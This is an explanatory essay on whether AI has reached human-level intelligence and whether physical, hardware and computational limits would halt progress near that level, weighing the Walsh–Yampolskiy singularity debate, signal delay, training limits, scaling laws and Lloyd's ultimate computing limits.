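Some researchers think AGI has already arrived. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that general intelligence means enough breadth and depth across many kinds of task. They think it is unfair to expect a machine to be perfect or to know every field, since nobody expects that of a person. They don't require a body or a humanlike way of thinking either. They published the comment in February, months before the year's biggest mathematical results.

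*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) sets a stricter standard. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and splits this into ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57%, with almost no points for storing long-term memories. Newer models would presumably score higher, but under this definition even exceptional skill in mathematics can't make up for lacking another ability.

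Many experts still expect AGI to be decades away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) cites a panel of 205 experts whose median date was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Such forecasts deserve some suspicion because the Riemann proof came about nine years before the date forecast on Metaculus. Dettmers has another reason to say no, since he counts physical work as part of AGI.

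If AGI means the full range of human cognitive work, nobody has shown that a machine can do it, and the rejected research papers are good evidence that machines can't do all of it yet. Someone who believes that the brain does something non-computable can therefore still hold that there is some cognitive task no chip will ever be able to do. But they should say which task, and mathematical proof, the traditional candidate, now looks like a poor choice.

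### Arguments that progress will stop near the human level

Someone could accept all this evidence and still doubt that chips can take machines much beyond people. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then build an even better one. Dettmers, who calls superintelligence a fantasy, replies that a superintelligence would face the same steeply rising need for resources as human researchers, even if it used them more efficiently. He expects such a machine to fill gaps in what AI can do without extending the frontier.

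This is a reasonable argument against runaway growth, but it doesn't explain why progress would stop around the human level, since costs rise with every step both below and above that level. His prediction about the frontier already looks doubtful in mathematics, where AI has helped prove things that no human had managed to.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, also doubts that machines will improve themselves exponentially, but in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) he still predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers Walsh's six arguments one by one.

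Walsh argues that the speed of light and the uncertainty principle limit every thinking machine. He adds that complex systems can have limits of their own. For example, primates with larger brains live in larger groups, which suggests that a person can keep up only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are close to it or that it is far above us. He also says that the physical limits for electronic machines are probably much higher than those for brains.

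Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be so distant that machines never reach them in practice. He also suggests that the constants of physics might change, but this doesn't support his argument. Neither side knows where the limits are. For machines to be capped at the human level, the same cause would have to limit both brains and data centres. Food supply and childbirth can't be that cause, because they don't limit data centres.

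To illustrate diminishing returns, Walsh imagines a machine whose every improvement is half the size of the one before. However many times it improves, it never exceeds twice its original intelligence. Yampolskiy replies, correctly, that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. But that sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. A machine that improved on this schedule could eventually pass any level of intelligence, but its progress would become so slow that it would seem to have stopped.

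Walsh argues from computational complexity that some problems get harder much faster than computers get better. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a million times more computing power allows only 20 extra items. Other problems, called undecidable, have no general method of solution. Yampolskiy answers that a machine can be superintelligent without solving these problems, which seems a sufficient reply because people can't solve them either. His hope that other kinds of computer would avoid the problem is much weaker, because quantum computers can't solve undecidable problems and nobody knows how to build a machine that could.

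Walsh thinks one of his strongest arguments is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how you learn it. In 2016 he could say that deep-learning algorithms had never improved themselves and that every advance had come from human effort. Yampolskiy agrees the argument is probably the best of the six objections.

Walsh's view has since become harder to judge. The Decoder reports that in 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model by itself, from a fairly vague instruction. Anthropic said in June that humans made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in the work it gives Claude, but also that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help. Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent a training method supports Walsh's view for now.

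### Distance, waiting and diminishing returns

Physics limits how large a single fast machine can be. Light travels about 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100. Signals in optical fibre move at about two-thirds of that speed, so a message takes 5 microseconds, or roughly 9,000 clock cycles, to cross a kilometre. The far ends of a data centre therefore can't operate in sync the way two parts of one chip can.

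The effect of signal delay depends on how often the chips exchange data. Suppose several chips share the work of a language model with 80 layers, and must exchange data twice per layer for every token. If each exchange had to cross a kilometre, the 160 exchanges would take 0.8 milliseconds, and the model could generate at most 1,250 tokens a second. In a rack 2 metres across, the signals would spend less than 2 microseconds in transit per token. Engineers therefore keep the chips that exchange the most data close together, although switches and software often add more delay than distance does.

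Signal delay limits the size of brains more severely, because nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second at most. Nick Bostrom calculated in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a brain would have to be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres for a signal to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. An electronic system with the same delay could be the size of a dwarf planet. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because the same delay matters more to a machine that thinks faster, but it still shows that signal speed doesn't favour brains.

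Training is harder to spread across many chips than running a finished model, because the chips must repeatedly combine their results before any of them can continue. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimated that, under their main assumptions, chips in a three-month training run begin to spend much of their time idle above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and a run beyond about 10³¹ FLOP is infeasible. Different model shapes or larger batches of data could raise both figures.

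This may be the best hardware argument for a ceiling, because it is quantitative. But the lower threshold is about 16,000 times the computation a human brain performs in its first 20 years, and the higher one is about 16 million times. Carlsmith's central guess puts that computation at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine that learned anywhere near as efficiently as a person would far surpass the human level before reaching either threshold, though one that learned a million times less efficiently might not.

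Added computing power also brings diminishing gains. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Jared Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reports that a model's error in predicting text is inversely proportional to roughly the 0.05 power of the computation used to train it. On that rule, halving the error takes about a million times as much computation. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, that increase would take between eight and nine years. However, a small drop in prediction error can come with a large gain in what a model can do.

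### Faster minds, and more of them

AI Myths cites Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as "intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds" in many general fields. A machine could surpass people by thinking faster or by combining many smaller intelligences, even if none of its individual thoughts were better than a human's. It could also surpass them by thinking better.

Chips have a clear advantage in speed. A Rubin running the 70-billion-weight model for one user writes about 600 tokens, or 450 words, a second. Someone who talked at 150 words a minute for a 2,000-hour working year would say 18 million words, which the chip would write in 11 hours.

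Walsh objects that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to, and that nobody has done the experiment. Walsh is more convincing about dogs, but his objection has less force for a system that can already do the task. A model that can prove a theorem in a month would be much more useful if it could do so in an hour, and for research with a deadline, only the faster model may be useful.

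Amdahl's law strictly limits how much adding workers can speed up a job. If 1% of the job consists of steps that have to happen one after another, 10,000 workers can finish it at most 99 times faster than one. The Navier–Stokes run suggests that some intellectual work can be divided well among many agents. In that run, 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which adds up to about 100 years of continuous effort. Many of them presumably explored dead ends, so that total doesn't measure how much of the effort was useful.

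People also work in large groups, but a company can start 10,000 copies of a trained model as soon as it has the chips. Yampolskiy lists other advantages of software, most of which brains lack entirely, such as working without rest, editing its own code and adding memory or processors.

Quality of thought is the hardest of the three to assess. The Riemann proof offers a hint, since Alpöge, an expert in the field, found many of Claude's suggestions astonishing. Torres reports that a writer at Quanta Magazine expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone understood it. But a proof can also be hard to understand because it is long and inelegant, and Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify this one greatly.

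### Which limit comes first

Seth Lloyd calculated the most extreme limit on computing speed in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to pass through at most 2E/πħ distinguishable states per second. A computer that used all the energy in one kilogram of matter (E = mc²) could therefore perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. That is more than 10²⁹ times the 16-bit computing power of the Colossus 2 data centre. Nobody will build such a machine, because it would run at hundreds of millions of degrees.

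The estimated ceiling for ordinary CMOS chips is much lower. At that ceiling, chips drawing one gigawatt would do about 3 × 10²³ 16-bit operations per second, not counting memory traffic. By Carlsmith's central guess, that is still enough for about 300 million human minds.

In a 2025 paper on AGI safety, Google DeepMind judged that ultimate physical limits are too distant to affect when advanced AI arrives. Burtsev likewise expects power, cooling and construction to hold AI back well before any fundamental limit does. In his model of AI development, he assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that available computing power grows by about 28% a year. In one of his scenarios, going from AGI to superintelligence takes about 12 years without any shortage of hardware.

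| Computing power available when software first makes AGI possible | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| 8 times what AGI needs | no delay |
| 2 times | superintelligence arrives about 4 years later |
| 0.75 times | AGI arrives about 1 year later, superintelligence about 8 |

The delays in the table follow from Burtsev's inputs, which he chose as illustrations, not estimates. The growth rate matters most, and 28% a year is very cautious. Epoch AI's figures show the computing power of all AI chips sold growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate it would grow a hundredfold in about five years, and construction would probably cause little delay in this scenario, at least until money or electricity ran short.
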